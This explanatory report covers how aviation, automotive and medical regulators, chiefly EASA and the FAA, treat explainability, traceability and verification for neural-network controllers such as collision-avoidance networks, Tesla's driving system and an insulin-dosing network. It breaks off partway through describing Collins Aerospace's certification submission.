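# Explanation requirements for neural controllers in aviation, automotive and medical device certification

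## What is a neural controller, and what can it mean to explain one to a certifier?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. A neural controller is a trained network whose output is a control action in a safety-related system, or advice that a person or machine acts on. Engineers have built such controllers for aircraft, cars and medical devices. The safety rules in those industries were developed for software that programmers write line by line, and much of the evidence behind an approval consists of documents that let one engineer follow another's reasoning. Because no one chooses a network's weights by such reasoning, regulators have begun to ask manufacturers for explanations. The term covers several quite different things.

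*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and output one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, the network at the core of the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) uses eight cameras to produce the path the car drives. AIDANET is a miniature network that sets insulin doses. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for a week in the trial reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025).

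Only the driving network is on the market. The collision networks are research models based on early prototypes of ACAS X, the planned successor to today's airborne collision avoidance system, and AIDANET has been tested in small trials. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW provisionally approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, according to its Finnish counterpart, Traficom (2026). EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) *Q&A* (2026).

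Two of these networks imitate existing calculations. The collision advisories come from a calculation whose results are stored in a table. Even a heavily thinned version of one such table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers train a small network to reproduce it. AIDANET likewise imitates an earlier dosing algorithm, using 11 Kb of storage instead of about 3,500 Kb. A review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that 99% of AIDANET's small automatic doses differed from the original's by less than 0.0317 units. In both cases an engineer can compare the network's outputs with the original's and measure the differences. Tesla's network learned to imitate good human driving, which has no table of correct answers to compare it with.

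Neural controllers also differ in size. The best collision networks had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes, or roughly 5,000 to 40,000 weights between those layers. *AutoE2E* (2026), an open-source driving model from the Autoware Foundation, has about 80 million parameters, and its developers have not yet shown it driving a car.

### How a safety-related product gets approved

Certification is approval by an authority, or by a body it recognises, that a product meets the relevant safety rules. Approval of cars is called type approval in Europe, and approval of medical devices is called marketing authorisation, but "certification" here covers both, as well as the approval of aircraft. As RDW explains, a car in the EU needs type approval before it goes on the road, whereas in the United States the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards.

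Engineers start by assessing hazards. They list what the product does, ask what would happen if each function failed, and grade the severity of the consequences. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the grades used in aviation, which run from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade and any protection from the surrounding architecture determine the function's development assurance level (DAL), a measure of how much evidence a component needs. DAL A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, requires the most evidence, and DAL E requires none.

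The automotive and medical device industries use similar grades, but their letters run in the opposite order to aviation's, with later letters being stricter. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. According to MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, no injury is possible in class A and only non-serious injury is possible in class B. Class C covers death and serious injury. The class depends on the worst situation a malfunction could cause after accounting for protections outside the software.

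A rule about explaining neural controllers can have one of three kinds of force, and much of the confusion about AI "requirements" comes from mixing them up.

Law is binding, so a product must comply with it unless its maker obtains an exemption. Tesla's dashboard exists because many paragraphs of UN Regulation 171 restrict what driver assistance systems of this type may do. Tesla could not propose another way of meeting them, so it asked for five exemptions. One would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

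Guidance is an authority's published view of how an applicant can satisfy the rules. CS 25.1309 is the central European requirement for systems on large aeroplanes. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases it as requiring a system to safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. This gives programmers little detail about how to comply, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also publishes AMC 20-115D, which recognises an industry standard, DO-178C, as an acceptable means of compliance for software. A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. An applicant may propose a different method, but must then persuade the authority that it is as good.

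DO-178C is a voluntary standard, written by a committee drawn largely from industry, and it has force only because authorities recognise it. In practice, manufacturers can have little choice about following a voluntary standard. The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 (IEC, *Medical device software*) describes its readers as manufacturers "who must show compliance to the standard to meet European Directives". Yet the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, noted in July 2026 that the amended version had still not become a harmonised standard, meaning one that EU law treats as presumptive evidence of compliance. Manufacturers follow it anyway, as the state of the art. The institute does not expect the second edition before about 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that a draft of that edition would replace the three classes with two levels.

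ED-324/ARP6983, the first aviation standard for machine learning, was still a draft according to the latest account. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing it, gave a target publication date of June 2026 in their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). By that June, the target had moved to December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The standard's users expect authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). Until they do, the draft is good advice for applicants, but following it is not a recognised way to show compliance.

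### Requirements, code and tests in ordinary software

Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the system must do and refine that into software requirements, then a design, then code. At each stage, they record which items at the stage above each new item implements. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) states that engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code. Tracing from requirements to code finds functions that someone forgot to build, while tracing back from code finds code that no requirement calls for, which is a concern in an aircraft.

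Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If tests for every requirement leave some code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The strictest version in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) defines formally. The tests must enter and leave the program at every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of every decision and every value of every condition, and show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For example, a warning might sound when the landing gear is up *and* the aircraft is below 500 feet. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would produce both outcomes, but they would also pass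 if the programmer had typed "or" in place of "and". MC/DC requires one test with both conditions true and two more in which only one condition is false. Those two expose the error, because the warning would sound when it should stay off.

The coverage that DO-178C requires depends on the assurance level. It requires MC/DC at DAL A, coverage of each decision's outcomes at DAL B and coverage of each statement at DAL C. ISO 26262 links safety requirements, design, code and tests in the same way, and recommends MC/DC most strongly at its top level. IEC 62304 covers requirements analysis, architecture, detailed design, unit verification, integration testing and system testing, with traceability throughout, but sets no comparable coverage criterion.

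Vidot and colleagues hold that classical programming does not need explainability as a separate topic, because the requirements and trace links already let a reader interpret each line of code. An auditor who wonders why a line exists can follow its link up to the requirement that gives the reason. The SAE International and EUROCAE slides describe ordinary design as "done by humans for humans".

### What a trained network breaks

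Suppose one weight between the second and third layers of the collision network is 0.37. No requirement specifies this weight. It affects the advisory for nearly every encounter, so an engineer cannot assign it to "turn away from an intruder on the right" or any other single function. The engineer can easily link the requirements to the whole block of weights, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from that link.

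When a controller relies on cameras, the requirement itself is also incomplete. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a runway detector. No one can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers collect millions of images and hope that the data will complete the requirement. The collision network, by contrast, imitates a table that is a full specification, so only the link from specification to weights is missing. Objections that networks "cannot be specified" therefore apply fully to the driving case but hardly at all to the other two.

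Structural coverage fails for a different reason: it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is essentially a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. The same loop runs whether the intruder is ahead or behind, so one test covers it. Testing ten thousand more encounters would not raise the coverage score, though the network could be wrong in any of them.

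Researchers have proposed substitutes that count the neurons that become strongly active during testing. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reviews early experiments and reports no significant correlation between these measures and a network's performance or its robustness to attack. It also argues that even better measures would be limited, because a test set that activates everything the network learned may miss the same cases as the training set.

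Without traceability and coverage, the usual argument that the software contains nothing unintended also fails, because a network's odd response to a rare encounter is not a separate block of unintended code that a reviewer could find. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a report for EASA saying that the link between requirements and implementation has become "statistical rather than deterministic". It also counts randomness at run time among the problems, since some models sample their outputs. Chatbots do this, but a frozen collision network gives the same advisory every time it gets the same numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but nobody can read off in advance what they will be.

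Tesla tells regulators that its network's way of choosing a path is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It offers statistics instead, including a rate of major collisions 40% to 69% lower than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It concedes that the fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even with perfect controls, these statistics would measure how often the system goes wrong without explaining why.

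### Six things that people call an explanation

A regulator who asks for an explanation of a neural controller can mean any of the following. The examples in the middle column are for the collision network.

| Kind of explanation | What it would contain | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Design rationale | Why the team chose a network, these inputs, this training data and this size | Certifier, auditor, later engineers |
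| Global account of the model | How the advisories vary over all encounters, and where a weak turn gives way to a strong one | Developer, certifier |
| Account of one output | Which inputs led to "strong left" in this encounter | Developer, investigator, an expert who must approve the output |
| Statement of confidence | How unlike the training data this encounter is, or how close the second-best advisory came | Pilot, runtime monitor |
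| Instructions and limits | Where the advisories can be relied on, and what to do elsewhere | Pilot |
| Log | Recorded inputs, outputs, times and software version | Accident investigator, the maker's safety team |

The first row is closest to the old trace links, and a careful manufacturer can supply it today, though a manufacturer can also write an impeccable design rationale without knowing what the weights do. The second and third rows require technical methods, and the literature on them is the least settled. Vidot and colleagues expect authorities to want such accounts when the safety level is high, to restore the confidence that traceability used to give. Delseny and colleagues, in a paper from the same year that shares one author, list "to what extent explainability is needed for certification" as an open question. They note that methods for showing that an explanation is correct were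 lacking. They also repeat the observation that a causal account complete enough to satisfy everybody could replace the network. This is a serious objection to demanding a full global account, but it has less force against an account of one output, which can be accurate and useful without explaining the rest of the network.

A statement of confidence helps the pilot judge how far to rely on "strong left", but it doesn't give the reason for that output, as is often assumed. A network can also be confident and wrong. The statement may be more useful to another part of the system than to a person. Delseny and colleagues describe a separate check that detects inputs far from the training data and then hands control to a fail-safe module or a human operator.

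The explanation a user needs depends on how much time they have. A doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis can stop and ask why the model preferred it to the alternatives, and Delseny and colleagues think an explanation of the output is definitely necessary there. A driver who has to take the wheel within seconds needs to understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve, and the actions still available. Explaining the network's internal logic could do harm by slowing the driver down. A driver who supervises the system all the time needs to know which object on the road the car is reacting to. RDW stresses that the driver of a Tesla with this system remains responsible throughout, which makes the instructions and limits part of the safety argument. The wearer of an insulin-dosing device may be asleep when it delivers a dose, so the explanations that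 matter are the instructions beforehand and the log afterwards.

The log helps an investigator build an explanation but does not itself explain the event. Because a frozen network gives the same output for the same input, an investigator who has the recorded inputs and the exact software version can rerun the event and look for an explanation of that one output. Delseny and colleagues also ask the investigator to establish the scope of the cause, meaning which other situations would trigger the same failure. This is seldom as hard in ordinary accident work. An engineer can often work out the scope of a faulty line of code by reading it, but a network requires something like a global explanation, at least for inputs close to those in the accident.

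EASA sorts these by audience into development explainability, for engineers, certifiers and investigators, and operational explainability, for the person using the system.

### Explanation and verification

Explanation is different from what certifiers call verification, which tests whether software has a stated property. An explanation identifies what an output depended on, even if no one thought to state a property about it.

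Suppose an engineer specifies that the collision network must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. Testing can check only some of those encounters, but formal verification can cover all of them by proving that no input in the region breaks the rule. Christensen and colleagues recount how Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten such properties for early collision avoidance networks, using an amount of computation that rises exponentially with the size of the network. Gariel and colleagues point out that many of the properties a certifier cares about, such as "performs well regardless of the weather", are hard or impossible to write in mathematical form, a problem that faster computers will not solve.

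An explanation might show that the "strong left" advisory depended mainly on the network's previous advisory and hardly at all on the intruder's position. This may not violate any stated property, and the advisory may even be correct, but a pilot or certifier would want to know. An explanation can also be accurate when the advisory is wrong, so its accuracy does not show that the advisory is correct.

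Christensen and colleagues verified their networks without needing to know why they answer as they do. They compared the networks with the original table at every point of its grid. The networks agreed with at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table supplied the right answer for the rest, so the combined system is correct at every grid point. The comparison proves nothing about the points in between. Where a complete reference like this table exists, a certifier could reasonably accept such a check without asking for an explanation of the weights. A driving network has no such reference, so the case for requiring an explanation is much stronger.

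The reliability of an explanation depends on how it was made. Heuristic explanations, such as saliency maps and SHAP scores, estimate what mattered to an output without proving it. A saliency map highlights the influential parts of an image, and SHAP scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs. These estimates may well be right, but an input marked as unimportant could still change the output in a slightly different case.

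A formal explanation comes with a proof that it holds for every input in a stated region. It can be abductive, giving a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the others take, or contrastive, giving a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output.

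## What does the European aviation regulator ask to have explained?

Whether a heuristic explanation is good enough for certification depends on what the authority asks for. EASA sets out its expectations in nineteen objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. Some cover the reasons behind a network's outputs, and others cover warning messages, pilot training and flight recorders. The objectives are guidance, and EASA is still working on the rules that would follow from them.

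### Guidance, a proposed rule and a draft

The objectives appear in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA writes that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA may refer to it in the documents that settle how a particular applicant will show compliance. In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product whose technology the ordinary rules do not cover. An objective that is only guidance for the industry can therefore become binding on a particular applicant.

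A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA consults on before making a rule. NPA 2025-07 came out on 10 November 2025, according to a conference paper by EASA (2026). It proposes what EASA calls "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU AI Act. These specifications are generic and do not by themselves change the rules for any particular kind of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a reprint of the agency's announcement, describes a plan for a second NPA in 2026 that would apply them to each domain's regulations. The regulations that EASA lists for possible amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and ground equipment.

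The second NPA had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported that day in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses, so there was no final decision either.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from knowledge written out explicitly. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, where the person using the system may be far away or absent. As draft guidance, it has less standing than Issue 02, but neither of the other two texts contains objectives for a controller of that kind.

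### Learning assurance comes first

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give a person "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. In its view, an applicant can offer this only after establishing that the network works. The applicant does so through planned activities called learning assurance, which must show that the team found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required, generalises and is robust. Without the resulting confidence, EASA writes, "AI explainability is impractical". This seems right, because a pilot gains little from knowing why an unreliable network chose "strong left".

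Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. For learning assurance, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, the team states what data it needs, then collects, labels and prepares it and divides it into separate sets. The team then trains the model and checks the result, including how well the model should perform on data it has never seen. In the second V, the team converts the trained model into the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware. It verifies this version too, because conversion can alter a network's behaviour, for instance if engineers round the weights to save memory.

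EASA has two extra objectives for networks that replace a slower reference model. The applicant should establish how accurate the reference is, and should identify and mitigate any uncertainty that the network adds. EASA's examples are engineering simulations, such as models of aircraft performance, so the collision network from the previous section fits the description only loosely. The accuracy of the reference still matters for that network, since a perfect copy of a flawed table would reproduce the flaws.

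EASA concedes that its W-shaped learning assurance process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network. Explanation therefore supplements learning assurance, though it also depends on it.

### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover development explainability, starting with planning. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the user who needs the system explained, along with their roles and expected expertise. EASA has in mind developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. Under EXP-02, the applicant states what each of them needs, and under EXP-03 it documents the methods that will meet those needs.

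The most substantial part of this is a short list under EXP-02. EASA expects explanations to support at least three goals:

- strengthening the link between input and output
- detecting residual bias in the trained model or the inference model
- the absence of unintended behaviours

To explain the input-output link in the collision network, an engineer might show how the advised turn changes as the intruder gets closer. Residual bias might appear as the network advising left turns more readily than right turns in mirror-image encounters. An unintended behaviour might be a narrow band of speeds at which the advisory flips to "clear of conflict" for no good reason.

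Explanations that met these goals would provide part of what trace links and structural coverage provide in ordinary software. The methods EASA mentions under EXP-03 are not strong enough to do this alone. They come from a 2021 project with the company Daedalean and apply mainly to networks that process images. To explain a whole network, an engineer can visualise the patterns its filters respond to, generate artificial images, or search for the inputs that activate part of it most strongly. To explain one output, the engineer can fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour near that input, display the network's internal activity, or draw a saliency map. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses. Some of the methods have no obvious use for the collision network, which takes only a few numbers as input.

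All of these methods are heuristic. An engineer who looks through a thousand saliency maps may discover that a runway detector is relying on the grass beside the runway. But finding nothing wrong would not establish that the detector has no unintended behaviours, because it could still misbehave on an image that nobody examined. EASA asks only that explanations "support" the goal, so an applicant can combine them with test results and other evidence from learning assurance. EASA leaves open how much the explanations should contribute.

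EASA lists EXP-04 to EXP-08 under explainability, but they describe runtime monitors. The applicant designs the system to indicate its confidence in its outputs and to check that this confidence stays within specified limits. The system also has to check that its outputs stay within performance limits and that its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which the learned component is meant to work. EASA wants the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A check on ranges alone would miss, for example, an intruder whose distance and speed are each within the permitted range but hardly ever occurred together in training.

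Under EXP-09, EASA asks for recordings that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards. It describes three uses for them: an airline can monitor its own operations for deviations, the manufacturer can look for drift (a gradual departure of in-service inputs from what the designers assumed), and official investigators can reconstruct an accident. For accident investigation, the recording should preserve the order of inputs and outputs and show when communication between the system and its user deteriorated, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's actions. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its data without power. Large aeroplanes already carry crash-protected recorders, so EXP-09 introduces less that is new than EXP-02 does.

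### Explanations for pilots and other users

EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability for users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. The applicant first works out what needs explaining about each output relevant to a user's task. EASA proposes five attributes for assessing an explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

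An explanation is understandable if its form is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). It is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the system's decision is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that it might include the system's goal, the context of its training, the weight it gave to each factor, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. If a system recommends diverting to another airport, for example, the crew might want to know how it weighed fuel against delay and which weather report it used. EASA points out that two pilots need to use the same weather source, because sources can disagree. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a Kairós Aeroespacial product that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty in this kind of decision. The company intends the crew to be able to trace the product's reasoning.

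Level of abstraction means the amount of detail in an explanation (EXP-13). EASA reasons that an expert needs less than a novice, and that anyone needs less when time is short. It adds that users may accept less detail if they trust the system and want more if their trust is low. This is a fair description of how people behave but a doubtful basis for design, because a pilot who trusts the system too much has the greatest need to see the reasons for its output. EASA warns in its conference paper that operators may "over-trust or under-trust system outputs". Where the system allows customisation, users should be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14).

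The applicant decides when each explanation will be available (EXP-15) and lets the user request more when needed (EXP-16). EASA counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", because they can draw on it later to work out why the system acted as it did. During operation, the system should inform the crew before it does anything that affects the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is lowering the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from it.

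Collision avoidance is usually time-critical, so a pilot who receives "strong left" would have to act on it and get the reasons later. This fits badly with EXP-12, because the explanation would come too late to help the pilot judge the advisory. The pilot would probably have to rely mostly on training and a clear display of the other aircraft's position.

EXP-17 is a single sentence stating that the applicant should ensure "the validity of the specified explanation" for each relevant output. EASA gives an "anticipated", or provisional, means of compliance for the other four attributes but none for validity.

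"Validity" most naturally means that an explanation must correctly identify what the output depended on. A pilot can tell whether an explanation is clear, brief enough and on time, but not whether it is true of the network. If the display highlighted the intruder's position as the reason for "strong left" when the network was responding mainly to its own previous advisory, the explanation would mislead the pilot despite being clear, concise and prompt.

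EASA expected research projects, certification projects and industry standards to complete its anticipated means of compliance. It singled out one research project, MLEAP, on the approval of machine learning applications. According to EASA's summary, MLEAP dealt with how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and whether algorithms and models are robust. An applicant could do well on all of these and still have no evidence that its explanations are valid.

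The last two objectives concern how the user responds to what the monitors detect. Training and instructions should include procedures for when a monitor reports low confidence or conditions outside the ODD (EXP-18). The user should also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19).

### From adviser to sole authority

EASA sorts applications into levels according to the system's authority, and how much the applicant has to explain to the user depends on the level. The table gives an example of each level and the explanation that EASA anticipates. The traffic display, virtual co-pilot and remote supervisor are EASA's own examples.

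| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that makes nearby traffic easier to see | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | The person, with advice | The network advises "strong left" and the pilot turns | Enough to decide whether to take the advice |
| 2A | The system, in tasks set in advance, under the person's full oversight | The aircraft starts the turn and the pilot can override it | Feedback on what the system has decided and is doing |
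| 2B | The person and the system, sharing a goal and reallocating tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue over a plan |
| 3A | The system, with a person who can step in | One supervisor on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

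The existing design rules at Level 1A are much stronger for cockpits than for air traffic control. The specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, already requires a flight deck that helps crews avoid errors and manage the ones they make. EASA found no equivalent requirement covering all of air traffic management, and it refers applicants in that field to existing human factors methods.

Suppose a manufacturer gives the collision network more authority without changing its weights. At Level 1B, the pilot needs help deciding whether to follow an advisory. At Level 2A, the aircraft carries out the turn, and the pilot needs to know what it is doing and when to intervene. The network could not reach Level 2B by itself, because EASA expects a collaborative system to assess solutions the user proposes and to argue for its own, and a network with five possible outputs can do neither. The manufacturer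 would have to build a good deal of other software around it.

The richest exchange of explanations occurs at Level 2B, but EASA expects the greatest change in how people and systems interact at Level 3A. A supervisor of several drones may have to decide whether to override one whose flight they have not followed. The explanation they need may be shorter than a virtual co-pilot's but harder to get right.

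At Level 3B, the manufacturer does not have to provide an operational explanation, even though the network has more authority than at any other level. This is because EASA defines operational explainability as serving the person who uses the system, and it apparently does not count passengers on a fully autonomous flight as users.

EASA would still expect development explainability, since it anticipates a need for it at every level from 1 to 3, with the amount depending mainly on how critical the system is. Removing the pilot would probably increase that criticality, because nobody would be left to catch a bad advisory. It would presumably also count as moving an approved component to a new application, in which case EASA expects the applicant to revisit all of EXP-01 to EXP-09. If the component only moves to a different onboard computer, the applicant can keep its earlier work on stakeholders,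 needs and methods but has to revisit confidence, monitoring and recording.

EASA's limits on assurance levels would probably stop the project before its explanation requirements did. For networks trained on examples with known correct answers, EASA will initially accept only components that contain nothing at DAL A or B, the two strictest levels. For networks trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only DAL D. A collision avoidance system with sole authority, whose failure could destroy an aircraft, would probably need DAL A or B unless other equipment protected against that failure. Even perfect explanations would not lift these limits, though EASA says it will reconsider them once it has more experience.

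EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and it allows further measures to mitigate the remaining risk. An applicant who falls short on explanation has therefore not necessarily failed, but it is hard to say in advance how large a shortfall EASA would tolerate.

### What the newer texts keep and change

According to EASA in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, NPA 2025-07 still classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion, and explainability remains part of the framework. Ryan reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so, like Issue 02, it does not cover Level 3. In slides on the proposal, EASA moves interaction with AI from its ethics objectives to explainability, and overreliance to human factors.

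The main difference is in legal force. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* says the NPA proposes acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. If EASA adopts them and the second NPA connects them to aircraft rules, applicants would have a recognised route to approval instead of objectives that EASA calls neither definitive nor detailed.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, the document keeps the distinction between development and operational explainability and extends the W-shaped process to cover symbolic AI. It adds a Level 0 for systems that analyse information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. EASA now describes the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions.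 This is useful evidence about where a network should work, but it does not explain why the network produced the output.

The draft would also relax Issue 02's ban on reducing assurance levels for items inside a learned component. It would allow a reduction of one level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. Because the amount of development explanation EASA expects depends on criticality, applicants might also have less to explain for a safer product.

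For Level 3, EASA proposes two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. The essay presents both as ways to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, which is surprising in the second case.

These arrangements would change who needs an explanation. A person responding to an alert has to understand quickly what has happened and what can still be done. An automated overseer could act on a low confidence value or a warning that an input lies outside the ODD, both of which EXP-04 to EXP-07 already call for. It would have little use for an account of goals and context written for a pilot.

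## How does the United States handle neural networks in aircraft, and what evidence has it accepted?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out with each applicant what evidence it needs, and has no equivalent of EASA's nineteen explainability objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products, while the FAA starts with particular products and expects general rules to follow from them.

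### One project at a time

The fullest account of this approach is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024. It is a strategy document, so it doesn't bind applicants or give them a means of compliance. In it, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for trained networks. These require an applicant to show that a system performs its intended function and doesn't introduce an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. Applicants have no accepted way to show this for a trained network, because the guidance for software relies on trace links that such a network lacks.

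The FAA fills the gap with issue papers, in which it and an applicant record a novel certification question and how they will resolve it. This can include setting a means of compliance for that project. Once the same question has come up in several projects, the FAA plans to generalise the answers into certification position papers on particular uses of AI. Eventually it would issue advisory circulars, the American counterpart of EASA's acceptable means of compliance.

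The FAA says it works this way because AI applications vary too much for a single guideline on evidence. This is plausible, since a network that recognises runways has little in common with one that approximates an equation. But a newcomer cannot tell in advance what the FAA will accept, and the FAA admits that this uncertainty keeps products off the market. Bezzecchi and colleagues want authorities to publish more detailed issue papers on common uses.

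The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. Engineers can examine a learned network before it flies. If they retrain it on data from service, the new version has to go through safety assurance again. A learning system has no final version to examine, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA considers this a research topic that may require new regulations, for example on recurrent certification.

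### Explanation in the roadmap

The FAA writes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations "are not readily extendable to AI". It also claims that nothing beyond a network's inputs and outputs can explain its internal dynamics. This is too strong, because engineers can inspect the weights and internal activity, as the heuristic methods that EASA lists do. But the claim helps explain why the FAA doesn't ask for a substitute explanation and looks instead to stress testing, formal methods and limits on what the network can do within the larger system. Explainability appears once, in a list of research topics, without a deadline.

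The roadmap identifies a problem that explanations might help with. The FAA and NASA are studying an approach to assurance based on three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, these require that the team define the right behaviour, the system implement it, and nothing else in the system cause unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Without trace links, engineers need another way to find unwanted functions. An explanation could show that an output depends on something it should not, but the FAA does not propose this use. It suggests that industry write a standard for validating "black-box" algorithms, at least for applications where judging a network by its inputs and outputs is adequate.

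The FAA also disagrees with EASA about what pilots need. EASA expects its Level 2B systems to negotiate with the pilot and argue for their own solutions. The FAA wants pilots to understand that a system containing AI is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". It also wants them to know the system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, and they would learn these mostly in training.

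### Policy since 2024

In the roadmap, the FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo on AI by the end of 2024, and to produce its first AI position papers in early 2026. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026), dated 30 March, suggests that applicants for small aeroplanes still had little guidance. It instructs anyone planning to use machine learning in a design to coordinate with the FAA, and warns that an issue paper may be necessary. The list cites position papers that applicants can follow for lithium batteries, but cites none in its entry on AI.

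The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers automation of every kind, including AI. It consists of guiding principles and terminology, and has no more legal force than the roadmap. The FAA sorts automated tasks into four categories:

- **Assistive:** the automation helps the pilot perform the task.
- **Supervised:** the automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it.
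- **Alternative:** the automation performs the task unsupervised, but the pilot can also perform it.
- **Autonomous:** the pilot has no means of performing the task.

The framework comes closest to operational explainability in its principle that a system's behaviour should be "predictable and unambiguous" to the pilot. A design could satisfy this principle without explaining any of its outputs, because a pilot can often predict what an autopilot will do without knowing why. The FAA also asks designers to consider what information a pilot would need in unforeseen conditions.

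A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and for turning subjects that often come up in issue papers into stable policy.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

The best-documented product to go through this process is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is DAL D, the lowest level that requires any evidence.

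Collins deliberately chose an easy case. At an industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. Even so, the company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe what the company submitted. It began with a white paper containing three kinds of information:

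- the network's architecture, its intended use and its ODD
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

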